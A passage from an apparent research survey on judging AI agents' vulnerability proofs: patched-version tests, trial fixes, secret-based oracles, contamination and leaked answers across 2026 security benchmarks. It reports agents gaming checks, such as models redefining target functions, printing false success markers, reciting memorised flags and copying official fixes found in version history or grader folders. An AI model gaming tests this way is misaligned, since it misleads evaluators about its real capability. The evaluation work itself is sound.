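| **Language-model judge with all three builds** | 455 | 4 | 13 |

The choice of rule greatly affects the score. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, actually solved 201 of the 344 tasks, or 58%. The same PoCs would have scored 70% under the first rule and 32% under the second.

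CyberGym's version of the test would miss fewer successes than the 204 missed by the rule in the table. That rule requires the program to exit normally on the fixed build, so it rejects a PoC if the fixed program reports a harmless error or the test machine runs out of memory. CyberGym requires only that the sanitizer report no crash, so it would accept some of the 204 PoCs, but Lee and colleagues do not say how many.

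Some of the remaining cases depend on what counts as the same flaw. For CVE-2023-31436, a PoC caused the expected out-of-bounds access in the expected kernel function. It caused the same type of error in the same function on the fixed build, and only the latest build handled the input safely. Lee and colleagues count this as a success, though one could object that the PoC had found a neighbouring flaw that developers repaired later. That objection has some merit for a benchmark about one particular CVE, but it matters little to someone who wants to know whether the agent found a real problem in the old code.

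Judgement is still needed with a third build. Lee and colleagues also tried a mechanical rule that accepts a PoC if either the fixed or the latest build runs it without crashing. The rule wrongly credited 61 successes, because a crash can disappear in one of those builds even if it came from the wrong part of the program or was the wrong type of error.

### When the crash disappears for another reason

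A PoC can pass the patched-version test without triggering the intended flaw. Suppose the greeting server's developers fix the missing length check by rejecting long names as soon as they arrive. Long names then no longer reach the logging function, which has its own buffer overflow. A PoC that crashes the logging function on the old version will have no effect on the fixed one. The PoC therefore passes the test for the flaw in the greeting code, although the agent has found a different flaw that nobody has repaired.

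This is more likely when an update contains many changes. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERBINGYM*, give agents a vulnerable and a fixed version of a program in compiled form, without source code or a description of the flaw. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects. An agent gets credit for recovering the vulnerability if its input makes the old version fail under a sanitizer but not the fixed one. Codex with GPT-5.6 did this in 88% of tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 in 85%, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 in 64%. (A separate test of whether the agents could exploit the programs gave much lower scores.)

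In the median task, the vulnerable and patched versions differ by 1,003 lines of source code across about 30 files, and the largest difference exceeds a million lines. These counts include changes unrelated to the security fix, any of which might have removed some other crash. The agents also have both versions, so they can look for any input that crashes only the older one. On a sample of 20 tasks, taking away the patched version reduced Codex's success rate from 90% to 55%. Part of the benefit of having it is legitimate, because comparing the versions can lead an agent to the intended flaw, as it would for a real attacker, but an agent could also use the comparison to find a different flaw that passes the test.

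Wijayadi and colleagues acknowledge that their crash test checks how the program exits rather than which vulnerability the agent triggered. One of their tasks is based on Open vSwitch, a program that directs network traffic. Codex found the intended flaw, a write to memory the program had already released. Kimi concentrated on another part of the code, where its input made the program fail an internal check. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that passing the crash test can encourage an agent to pursue the wrong explanation.

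The 88% is therefore best read as the share of tasks in which Codex found a crash that the newer version did not have. Many of these were probably the intended flaw, but the crash test can't show how many. An evaluator could get a clearer answer by applying only the security fix to the old version. Comparing the crash's location and type with those of the known flaw would also help. Neither method would expose the logging flaw in the greeting server if it caused a similar crash, so someone still needs to trace the cause in doubtful cases.

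### Reaching code without a known flaw

All these benchmarks need known vulnerabilities and their fixes. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by testing one skill required to find vulnerabilities. A fuzzer runs on real programs, and the benchmark records when an input first reaches a new branch, which is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point. An agent then gets the source code and must construct an input that takes the same branch. The agent does not see the fuzzer's input, but the existence of that input proves that the task is possible.

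For the greeting server, a target might be the code that runs only when a name contains an accented letter and the user has chosen French. The agent would have to find that code, work out the conditions and write an input that meets them. The grader can check the result automatically, without anyone having to decide whether what the agent found is a vulnerability.

The benchmark has 60 such tasks in 16 programs. Shi, Lin and colleagues tested seven models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families, all using Claude Code. On average the models succeeded in 19.3% of tasks when they had to submit an input without trying it, and in 36.4% when they could check how close each attempt came. Qwen3.8-Max did best in both settings, with 50.0% and 55.0%. With feedback, the models reached the right function in about three-quarters of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the conditions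 for the branch.

These skills matter for building a PoC because an agent cannot demonstrate a flaw, however well it understands it, unless its input reaches the faulty code. But SWE-Test's fixed tasks specify which code to reach, whereas someone looking for a new vulnerability has to decide which code is suspicious. Reaching the right code may also not be enough. Shi, Lin and colleagues point out that fuzzers had executed the faulty line in FFmpeg more than five million times without revealing its vulnerability, because none of their inputs met the conditions for a failure.

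A third part of the benchmark comes closer to testing discovery. Agents spend 12 hours on each of 11 programs trying to reach as much new code as possible, starting with inputs that a fuzzer collected in 72 hours. They also report any bugs they find. Five models found 13 distinct bugs that the researchers confirmed, though the paper does not say how many were vulnerabilities.

The models that reached more new code generally found more bugs. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview reached the most and found seven bugs, while Qwen3.7-Max reached the least and found none. Five models are too few to establish a reliable relationship, and it doesn't always hold within individual programs. In CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest coverage score, 0.33, but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview scored 0.22 and found two. Shi, Lin and colleagues call their fixed-target test a proxy.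 It can help explain why an agent fails to build a PoC, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities the agent would find.

### When no patch exists

Evaluators cannot use the patched-version test on newly discovered vulnerabilities, the findings that matter most to a maintainer, because no patched version exists yet. They can use a trial fix, a benign control and repeated runs instead, but each rules out different mistakes.

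A trial fix is a repair written to test an explanation of the crash. If an agent blames a missing length check, someone can add the check and run the PoC again. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects, has the agent write the fix itself. The agent gets the code without a description of the flaw, and must produce a PoC that crashes the program and a patch that stops the crash. The patched program must still pass its developers' tests, which prevents the agent from succeeding by disabling the affected feature.

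Because the flaws are historical, Shi, Rheem and colleagues can also check whether the agent's patch stops the original proof of concept for the known vulnerability. The figures below are cumulative, so each stage counts only tasks that passed all earlier stages.

| Model | PoC causes a crash | Agent's patch stops it | Developers' tests pass | Patch also stops the known PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
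| **GPT-5.4** | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit** | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its patch stopped the known proof of concept in only 22.2%. Shi, Rheem and colleagues attribute the gap to agents finding other flaws, which they count as successes. That is fair when nobody has told the agent what to look for. But incomplete repairs of the known flaw would produce the same gap.

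The trial fix eliminated very few candidates, as about 97% of the tasks in which GPT-5.4 caused a crash also passed the next two stages. That may mean that nearly all the crashes were real flaws, or that the test is easy to pass. Some agents added a check where the sanitizer had reported the crash without fixing the underlying mistake. A trial fix can also make a false demonstration look more convincing. If someone had added a null-pointer check to OpenSSL, the misleading script for CVE-2020-1967 would have stopped crashing, which would have seemed to confirm the vulnerability. So the fix should target the mistake identified in the report, and a reviewer should check that the program could really reach the state that causes the crash.

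A benign control keeps the script and the program the same but replaces the attack with a harmless input. For the greeting server, a good control would be a name that just fits in the buffer. If the server still crashes, the length of the name is not the cause. This control would expose a faulty harness that ignores the user's input and calls the copying code with no name.

In the reproducibility audit, seven of the 19 controls still produced the signal. Two of those seven signals had disappeared on the patched version, so the patched-version test alone would have missed the problem. The scripts may have been reacting to some other difference between the versions. Three other signals passed the control but persisted on the patched version, so both tests are worth running when a patch exists. A few flaws have no suitable control, and Chen marked two cases as not applicable because no harmless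 input could be distinguished from the attack.

Repeated runs help when a crash depends on timing or on how the program happens to arrange its memory. They show whether a result is repeatable, but they can't correct a mistake that happens every time, as with the OpenSSL script, which would have crashed the program on every run.

An evaluator also needs repeated runs to tell whether a trial fix has stopped a crash. Suppose a PoC crashes the original program in 30% of runs, and each run is independent. Even if the fix does nothing, the chance of three clean runs in a row is 0.7³, or about 34%. It takes nine clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. The evaluator should therefore measure how often the PoC crashes the original program before deciding how many times to run it on the patched one.

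## Showing that an attacker gains something

Testers can find out what an attacker could do with a flaw by setting up the software as its users would and checking whether an attack achieves something. A crash alone doesn't show this, even if it passes the patched-version test. The method also works for flaws that never cause a crash.

### Two kinds of proof

*Antiproof*, published in July 2026, separates proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) from proofs of exploitability (PoEs). A PoV, such as a sanitizer crash in a harness, shows that a program has violated a security property in isolation. A PoE is an end-to-end test in which an attacker gains a capability against a deployed system, such as running code on it, reading its files, getting past its login or putting it out of service. A PoE may need to combine several flaws.

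To obtain a PoE for the greeting server, the tester would install it as a customer would, without the sanitizer and with the operating system's usual defences on. The attacker could only send it names over the network. If the server then goes down for everyone else, the attacker has demonstrated a denial of service.

A flaw can have a PoV but no PoE, for example when the server rejects long names before they reach the copying code. A tester can also obtain a PoE without any tool that recognises the underlying mistake. If a stranger reads a customer's private file, they have clearly gained something, even though no sanitizer has reported an error.

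### Planting a secret

A tester shouldn't rely on an attacking program's own report that the attack worked. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had language models write Java programs to demonstrate 20 known vulnerabilities. Each program had to check the effect of its attack and then print a success marker. In 116 of 338 runs the program passed the checks made while it ran, but 51 of those 116 programs had reported success without reaching the location of the known vulnerability.

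A challenge-response oracle avoids this problem. Before each attempt, the checker generates a random secret and puts it where only a successful attack could reveal it. To test whether an attacker can read files, *Antiproof* stores the secret in a protected file and accepts the proof only if the attacker returns it. To test for a login bypass, it places a relay in front of the protected pages, and the relay gives out the secret when a request gets through without authentication. In both tests, a false report of success fails because the model has practically no chance of guessing the secret. To test file writing, *Antiproof* reverses the procedure by giving the attacker the secret at the start and requiring them to make it appear in a place they should not be able to change.

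Denial of service is an exception because there is nothing to reveal. The checker tests whether the program has stopped running, stopped responding or failed to finish in time. An overloaded test machine could produce the same signs.

The attacker must also be unable to tamper with the test. *SmartPoC* (2025), which concerns programs that run on blockchains, warns that a model can pass by redefining functions in the target instead of exploiting the flaw. *Antiproof* therefore runs the attack in a separate container that can reach the target only over a network. In its tests on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) changes the secret each time, repeats the test with memory arranged differently, and collects the result through a separate channel, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer.

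Some studies use a different check for each weakness class. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), a code-injection attack has to call a marker function, and an attack that escapes from a permitted folder has to print the contents of a prepared file. Before testing for command injection, the system deletes traces of earlier attempts, since a leftover file could make a failed attack look successful. An oracle based on the attacker's gain needs fewer variants. The code-execution oracle in *Antiproof* can confirm nine of the ten weakness classes that attackers exploited most in 2025. It can't confirm cross-site scripting, because the attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser rather than on the server.

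This shifts human judgement from individual reports to the test environment. If the environment contains the wrong version, or an optional feature that nobody uses, even a perfect oracle will confirm attacks that don't matter. In *Antiproof*, a language model checks that each environment runs the right software, that it starts properly, that the supposed attacker can reach the affected part, and that the evidence comes from the target rather than from the attacking program. People then review the reusable environments and the oracles by hand.

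### From 17,574 candidates to 12 CVEs

*Antiproof* first tested its system on 66 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 46 came from BountyBench, a benchmark built from bug-bounty reports, and 20 from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. The system detected 64 with GPT-5.5. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, searching directly for 30 minutes per target, found 39 on average, and the best conventional tool found 17.

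This result measures recall and provides little evidence about false alarms, since the system's static detectors (programs that search source code for suspicious patterns) flagged 32,705 candidates in the same targets. It may also overstate how well the system would do on unfamiliar flaws. The developers refined the detectors on known vulnerabilities, aiming to miss none, and studied over 400 CVE reports from the projects they evaluated. They tried to prevent the detectors from fitting particular flaws too closely, but they don't describe keeping the 66 test cases out of that process.

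They then scanned the current versions of 50 widely used systems, totaling 136 million lines of code. The detectors flagged 17,574 candidates, and the system produced PoVs for 1,212 of them and PoEs for 510. For lack of time, the developers selected only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure. These had led to 12 CVE identifiers by publication.

Most of the 510 proofs were never in the queue for an identifier, so dividing 12 by 510, which gives about 2%, does not measure the share of proofs that are real. Disclosure is also slow. The tracker on the Antiproof website, which gives a slightly different total, lists 13 reserved CVEs, nine of them still under embargo. Several proofs may also exploit the same flaw, and some correct findings receive no new identifier. For example, the developers reported a serious flaw in SGLang, which runs language models, on 10 March 2026. A day later Orca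 Security published the same flaw, which already had a CVE identifier credited to Orca.

The 12 CVEs are good evidence that the system can find serious flaws, including some that let strangers run code on machines that serve AI models. But they don't confirm the other 498 proofs. The paper doesn't state how the developers chose the 100 findings or how many of those survived review, so it gives no basis for estimating how often the system's accepted proofs are wrong.

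Even a correct PoE holds only for the configuration it was run in. The tracker describes one SGLang flaw that outsiders can reach only if the operator has changed the default address, and another that exists only when an optional feature is switched on. Both conditions are realistic, since operators have to change the address to serve remote users and SGLang's documentation recommends the feature for two popular models. But anyone running the default settings is not exposed to either flaw, and a report should make that clear.

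### Flaws that never crash

A business-logic vulnerability lets an attacker break a rule specific to one application, often with a request that would be legitimate from someone else. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, give an example from Graylog, a tool for managing system logs. Ordinary users may create access tokens for their own accounts. In the vulnerable version, they could also name an administrator as the token's owner and gain the administrator's powers. The server's response looked the same in both cases, so neither a crash detector nor a check of the response code would have revealed the flaw.

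In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 such vulnerabilities that also disguises the applications to test for memorization. Hidden instruments in each application record whether the forbidden effect occurred. For 59 vulnerabilities the main evidence is a change in stored data, for another 59 it is protected content in a response, and for the remaining 14 it is a side effect such as a message to an outside address. In the Graylog task, an attack counts as successful only if a user without the required permission obtains a working token for someone else's account.

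An oracle like this could easily flag normal use as an attack. So before Yang and colleagues admit a task, they replay a known exploit on the vulnerable and patched versions, and the oracle must respond only on the vulnerable one. Where it makes sense, they also test it with a legitimate action, the wrong user, the wrong object and an unfinished sequence of steps. They reviewed every recorded attempt in their evaluation and found no false positives or false negatives, though they note that this doesn't prove there were none.

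The best of the six agents in the main evaluation, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Some failures show why an agent's own opinion is poor evidence. In one application, MiniMax M2.5 took a response code meaning "OK" as proof of success, although the page displayed "401 Unauthorized". But each hidden oracle recognises only one violation. On the code-hosting program Gitea, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects and got no credit because the oracle was built to detect a different one.

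*MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation by testing security properties instead of particular flaws. It includes 495 probes, which are executable checks, for 13 Android apps. The app for Home Assistant, for instance, reports a phone's location to a server that can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. No other app on the phone should be able to change that location. After an agent's attack is replayed, a probe reads the location from the server and triggers if it has changed. An agent using GPT-5.5 found that the Home Assistant app accepted location messages from any other app. The probe detected this attack, although nobody had reported the flaw when the researchers wrote the probe.

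Five agents made 500 attempts, and 124 triggered a probe. Zhang and colleagues then replayed these attacks on vulnerable and patched builds, writing most of the patches themselves because no official fix existed yet. The results differed between the two builds for 120 of the attacks. One of the other four reached the same result by two routes, so closing either one left the other open.

Zhang and colleagues say that 120 out of 124 should not be read as a false-positive rate of 3%. The comparison establishes which piece of code made the attack possible, not whether the app's developers meant to forbid the result. Home Assistant's developers had deliberately let other apps contact the faulty component so that automation tools could request location updates. If they had also wanted those tools to set the location, the probe would still have triggered and the patch would still have stopped it,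 but there would have been no vulnerability. Maintainers have validated 12 of the 23 previously unreported flaws that the project found, which is better evidence that the probes test the right things.

Two further tests measured the probes' errors. An attack that did nothing triggered no probe in any of 25 combinations of app and attacker. The probes caught 19 of 24 exploits known to work. Four of the five they missed had effects that no probe checked properly, and the fifth needed a live victim to open something. An attack may therefore have succeeded even if no probe triggers.

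The benchmark also includes general probes, which look for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records. These ran only in the tests with a malicious app on the victim's phone. In those tests, 80 attempts succeeded and none triggered a general probe, so a study that relied only on such probes would have scored all 80 as failures.

### What would establish each class of flaw

The minimum evidence needed to establish a flaw therefore depends on its weakness class. In the table below, "synthesis" marks entries that extend the published methods to cases where the studies discussed here set no standard. All the rows assume that the attacker in the threat model can supply the input.

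| Class | Least evidence | Usual oracle | Typical false result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory corruption** | The attacker's input makes the program misuse memory | Sanitizer | A crash that only a faulty or over-privileged harness can cause | *Antiproof* |
| **Injection** | The attacker's text runs as a command, query or code | Marker function or file | The test prints the marker or creates the file itself | Gezgin and colleagues and the Node.js study |
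| **Authorization** | One user reads or changes something reserved for another | Test accounts with different rights, one holding protected data | An "OK" response that in fact refuses access | Yang and colleagues |
| **Business logic** | A result that a stated rule of the application forbids | Check of the application's state before and after | A change that the developers meant to allow | Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
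| **Information leak** | The attacker returns a secret they could not have known | Random secret in a protected place | Public data, or a secret planted where real data never sits | Oracle from *Antiproof*, rest synthesis |
| **Denial of service** | Other users lose the service after input of a modest size | Crash, health check or time limit | A slow or overloaded test machine | Oracle from *Antiproof*, rest synthesis |
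| **Cryptographic misuse** | The attacker reads or forges a protected message, or the program visibly breaks a rule that its security depends on | Secret message to recover, or a check for the broken rule | A weak method used where nothing needs protecting, or a key fixed by the test | Synthesis |

Of all the weakness classes, cryptographic misuse least requires a full attack as proof. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, a tester can confirm the mistake by comparing the nonces. Recovering the messages might take far more work and would add little, provided that an attacker could see both encrypted messages. The tester still needs to check that the program itself chose the repeated nonce, since test code often fixes such values to make results repeatable.

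### Should a report have to include an exploit?

Maintainers who insist on a working exploit can reject many bad reports with little effort. An invented flaw cannot reveal a planted secret, and a real bug that no attacker can reach won't give anyone a new capability in a realistic installation. Gezgin and colleagues found that 44% of the demonstrations that had passed the run-time checks never reached the vulnerable code, which suggests how much effort this requirement could save.

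But a missing exploit can also mean that whoever tried to build it wasn't skilled enough. In FreeBSD, an operating system, *Antiproof* produced 180 PoVs and only three PoEs. Perhaps an attacker could never use most of the other 177, in which case the stricter test spared the maintainers a great deal of work. Or perhaps the model failed to build exploits that a skilled person could have built. The numbers fit either explanation, and the paper points out that a rejected proof doesn't show that an attacker couldn't gain the capability.

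Lee and Brumley provide clearer evidence that such a rule rejects real flaws. They gave models 41 known V8 bugs and the official fixes, with all of Chrome's usual defences for the engine switched on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug. As of May 2026, the eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often crashed the program, but only GPT-5.5 ran code of its own choosing, and on only one bug. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so on 18. If maintainers had required code execution, they would have accepted one report from GPT-5.5 and 18 from Mythos Preview, although the bugs were the same. Today's models would probably exploit more of them.

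The verdict also depends on which defences are on. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 known flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 with standard defences disabled. Success rates fell substantially when the researchers enabled those defences. Testing with defences on gives a better idea of the present danger to a typical user, while testing with them off can show what would happen to users who lack them, or after somebody bypasses them. Either setting is valid, but a study's threat model is incomplete unless it specifies which one was used.

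Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. *Antiproof*'s scan of 50 systems cost $2,828 in computing and model fees, or about $5.50 per PoE. That excludes the time people spent reviewing environments, which can be considerable. Zhang and colleagues needed about 30 hours per app to write and review their probes, even with AI assistance. A large project can spread that work over hundreds of reports, but a volunteer with a small library may never receive enough reports to justify it.

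A working exploit is also dangerous if it leaks before users have installed the fix. Zhang and colleagues withhold the agents' exploits and logs for this reason, while Yang and colleagues publish theirs because every flaw in their benchmark is already public and has a fix. AI companies' safeguards against misuse can also make a model refuse the work, and a refusal doesn't show whether the flaw is real. Claude Opus 5 refused at some point in 42% of the MobileCyBench runs for which a transcript survives, despite having special access for security work. In an additional test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra refused in all 20 attempts.

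*Antiproof* mentions an out-of-bounds read of a single byte as a bug that can be hard to exploit on its own, which makes it a good test of both positions. Suppose the greeting server reads one byte too many whenever a name exactly fills its buffer. AddressSanitizer will report this every time, so a PoV is easy to obtain. If the server only checks whether the extra byte is zero and then discards it, the attacker usually learns nothing of value. A maintainer who demands an exploit will rightly refuse to call this a vulnerability, and can fix it as an ordinary bug.

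If the server includes the extra byte in its greeting, the attacker learns its value. A challenge-response oracle can confirm this. The tester puts a random byte next to the buffer and checks whether the attacker can report it. A guess would be right one time in 256, so the tester should repeat the test with a new random byte each time. The chance of guessing four in a row is 1 in 256⁴, or about one in 4.3 billion. But passing the test shows only that the byte leaks, because the tester put the secret there. The real server may keep only a zero in that position, so showing a gain requires finding out what the deployed program stores there.

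The byte might also be part of a memory address, which would help an attacker only in combination with a second flaw. A strict rule would reject the report until somebody found the second flaw, which could leave the first unrepaired for months. It makes sense to require an exploit from anyone who claims that an attacker gains something, but not from someone who only reports the bug. For the one-byte read, the sanitizer's output and a note that nobody has yet demonstrated a gain would be enough to justify the repair.

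## Whether the system found the flaw itself

Suppose an agent proves that a stranger can crash the greeting server with a long name. The proof is equally good whether the agent worked the flaw out from the code, remembered it from a public report, or read about it in a file the testers forgot to remove. That is enough for someone who only wants to repair the server, but anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do with other software also has to ask whether the flaw was new, whether anybody told the agent where to look, and whether it reached the result by the route the testers intended.

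### New to whom?

A one-day is a flaw that is already public, unlike a zero-day, but some users may not have installed the fix. Rediscovery means finding a flaw that somebody else found earlier. It can be honest, as with the SGLang flaw that Antiproof's developers reported a day before Orca Security published it.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the flaw or its fix. This is a serious problem for benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities. They can only test rediscovery, and a model that recalls the flaw from its training data gets the same score as one that finds it through analysis.

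### Hiding the name of the software

AnonVul, the benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws with hidden oracles, also tests how much agents gain from recognising the software. Yang and colleagues keep each application's roles, permissions and workflows, because an agent needs them to work out who should be allowed to do what. They replace product names (Graylog became "operations-console") and remove version numbers, advisory identifiers, and combinations of web addresses and port numbers that would identify the product. They find these clues by searching the source code and then using the running application as ordinary users would. They then check that these changes have not affected how the vulnerable and patched versions respond to a known exploit.

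Yang and colleagues also tested 20 of the flaws with the product's name and version number restored. Six systems tried each flaw with and without the source code, which makes 240 attempts per condition. They succeeded in 51 attempts (21%) when the software was disguised and 98 (41%) when they could see its name and version number. On Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to 12 of 12.

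Memorised answers probably explain only part of this increase. The agents drew on prior knowledge in 31% of the attempts with visible names, but some of that knowledge was about how the product works rather than its past flaws. A human tester would use such knowledge too, and real attackers usually know what they are attacking. The score with names is therefore a better guide to attacks on well-known products, and the disguised score to attacks on software the model has never seen.

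Names can also mislead a system. On Gitea, Kimi K2.6 spent its whole attempt pursuing old vulnerabilities it recalled instead of the actual flaw. Restoring the names turned 64 failures into successes and 17 successes into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to luck, since each system had only one attempt per condition.

Disguising names made much less difference in *CheckerBench*. On 100 tasks, it cut the share in which Claude Opus 4.8 recalled the exact CVE from 10% to 1%, but the success rate fell by only three percentage points. Those tasks describe the vulnerability, so an agent gains less from remembering it. Contamination probably matters most when a system has to find the flaw without help.

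### Other remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main costs |
|---|---|
| **Disguise the software** | Expert work on every application, and some clues may remain |
| **Use flaws published after the model's training** | Small samples, which go out of date when a new model appears |
| **Plant flaws by hand** | The flaws may not resemble the mistakes that programmers really make |
| **Test on live targets** | Nobody knows how many flaws there are, and the test is hard to repeat |

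Wang and colleagues compared results on CyberGym flaws from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of 1,365 older flaws and 5.6% of 142 newer ones, while three other models did slightly better on the newer flaws. None of the differences was statistically significant. This is evidence against a large contamination effect, but the samples of 88 to 142 newer flaws were too small to rule out a moderate one.

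Newer flaws may also be easier or harder for other reasons. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) cites a study in which performance was sometimes better on records from after the cutoff and attributes this to differences in the records.

Newly disclosed flaws are a good test only for a short time, because later models may have trained on them. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes benchmarks that used material from 2022 to 2024 to avoid contamination, but current models may well have trained on material from that period. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people copy new benchmarks into forums and other datasets so quickly that developers struggle to keep them out of training data. Monthly updates, like VulSpot's, can help, but scores from different months are then based on different flaws.

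A model cannot have memorised a newly planted flaw. This is one advantage of hand-made flaws like those in AIxCC, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. But Yang and colleagues caution that success on artificial flaws may not carry over to real ones.

Live security competitions are another source of fresh tasks. Many consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, CTFusion, in which agents scored 6.3% on live challenges and 14.4% on a reused set. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the live challenges may have been harder.

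Evaluators can also use the latest versions of real programs. Wang and colleagues gave agents the code of 431 projects and asked them to find any vulnerability. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 zero-days by hand. It could not have memorised public reports of those flaws, because there were none. But like any search of real software, the test cannot measure recall.

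### How much help the system had

An agent that receives a full description of a flaw has a much easier task than one that receives only a repository.

| What the system receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| **Code alone** | Find suspicious code, identify the flaw and trigger it |
| **Code and the type of flaw** | Find where that type of flaw occurs, then trigger it |
| **Code and the names of the affected files** | Recognise the flaw in those files, then trigger it |
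| **Code and a description of the flaw** | Locate the details and build an input that triggers it |
| **The description and a crash trace** | Build an input that reaches a known location |
| **All of these and the official patch** | Work out which input the old version mishandles |

(Some studies stop before the trigger and ask only for a written finding or a list of files.)

CyberGym can give the same agent several of these levels of help. GPT-4.1 succeeded about 9% of the time with a description, and much more often with the crash trace and the patch. With the code alone, it triggered 5 of the 142 flaws (3.5%) disclosed after its training cutoff. Its code-only rate on the whole benchmark was the same, so memorisation probably contributed little to that result.

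Some systems benefit more from help than others. In AnonVul, access to the source code raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 11% to 25%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 20% to 27% and Kimi K2.6's from 5% to 7%. GPT-5.4 rose from fourth of six to second, so a ranking at one level of help may be wrong at another.

Telling a system which files are affected can help it greatly to find a flaw. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether small, cheap models could rediscover 95 CVEs credited to the AI system of their company, AISLE. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of them in four passes. But the researchers had told it which files to examine, in each case between one and seven, with a median total of 911 lines. They call this "a substantial localization oracle" and say the benchmark does not test searching a whole repository. The result therefore does not show that cheap models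 can do everything the original system did.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tests whether an agent can locate a flaw, which HoF-Bench leaves out. The agent receives only the general CWE description of a weakness and has to name the affected files. In one small JavaScript library, GPT-5.5 named the one affected file. In another run, the agent searched the directories but never opened that file, and it ran out of commands before submitting an answer.

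A system can also get help from details that studies often omit. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, had Claude Sonnet 4.0 repair 112 known bugs. When they told it how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ repairs that stopped the known PoC rose from 72% to 92%. The increase is only five of 25 cases, but it makes sense because C and C++ projects use many different build procedures. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, whose projects are more uniform.

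The form of a PoC mattered too. Showing the model a readable test program raised its success rate on Go projects from 69% to 95%, but giving it an opaque binary file for C and C++ projects had no effect. These results come from an older model repairing flaws, so the numbers will not apply directly to current systems that search for flaws. Le and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompt and list of tools, and reporting scores both with and without such help.

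### How agents really got the flag

Evaluators usually score a capture-the-flag challenge by comparing the submitted string, or flag, with the correct one. Milner and colleagues examined how agents had obtained the flag, using the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. In each log, they looked for the first step that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. They counted a success as "execution-backed" only if the exploit came first and the target then revealed the flag.

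Of the 1,056 flags that agents recovered, 72.9% met this standard. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning, without an attack that could be confirmed from the log, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. Some of these were legitimate solutions, so the standard is too strict for a few challenges. The remaining 16.2% had no adequate support.

Memorisation caused few of these unsupported successes. In 151 cases the flag was exposed, for example in a file that the agent could read without attacking anything. The agent recalled the flag or looked it up in only 17 cases. One agent, unable to download the program it was supposed to analyse, called the challenge "well-known" and gave the flag from memory. Another could not reach its target and found a published solution on GitHub. The 17 cases probably understate the influence of memory, because a success still counts as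 execution-backed when the agent remembers a solution and then carries it out on the target.

Counting only execution-backed successes lowered every model's score by about 17 to 23 percentage points and changed the ranking. The size of the correction depended more on the benchmark than on the model. On Cybench, 31% of the recovered flags were unsupported, compared with 9% on CTFTiny.

A new random flag for each run, like the secrets in a challenge-response oracle, would stop agents from reciting a memorised one. It would not help if the new flag were as exposed as the old one, which is a fault in the challenge rather than in the agent. Evaluators also need to read the whole log. A simple keyword check on the command that first produced the flag marked 28% of the execution-backed successes and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it could not tell them apart. The method of Milner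 and colleagues relies on language models to interpret the logs, but security researchers who rechecked 92 cases agreed with the classification of 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the flags classed as having no demonstrated exploit.

### Answers left in the test environment

Software projects normally keep a version history, which records every change to the code. To build a benchmark task, researchers go back to the version before a fix. If they leave the later history in place, the agent can look up the fix.

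Le and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a security bug in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the version history for that issue, found a repair that made the same change as the official fix, and copied it almost line for line. They point out that a human developer would sensibly do the same. The agent had completed its task, but its success was little evidence that it could have devised the repair itself.

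In two other cases, an agent found the official fix through a web search, and one read it in a folder intended only for the grading program. Le and colleagues then surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used in vulnerability repair research and found that six leave the full version history in place. They did not measure how often agents had exploited this, so the survey identifies a risk but not how much it inflated published scores.

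The same leak would distort a test of finding flaws, since a fix shows where the flaw was. Evaluators can remove the later history, block web access and keep the answers where the agent cannot read them. They should also check the logs for signs that the agent saw the fix, and report such runs separately. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a re-analysis of 1Password's study of AI-written patches, in which the reviewers had to exclude cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix.

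### Many finders, one flaw

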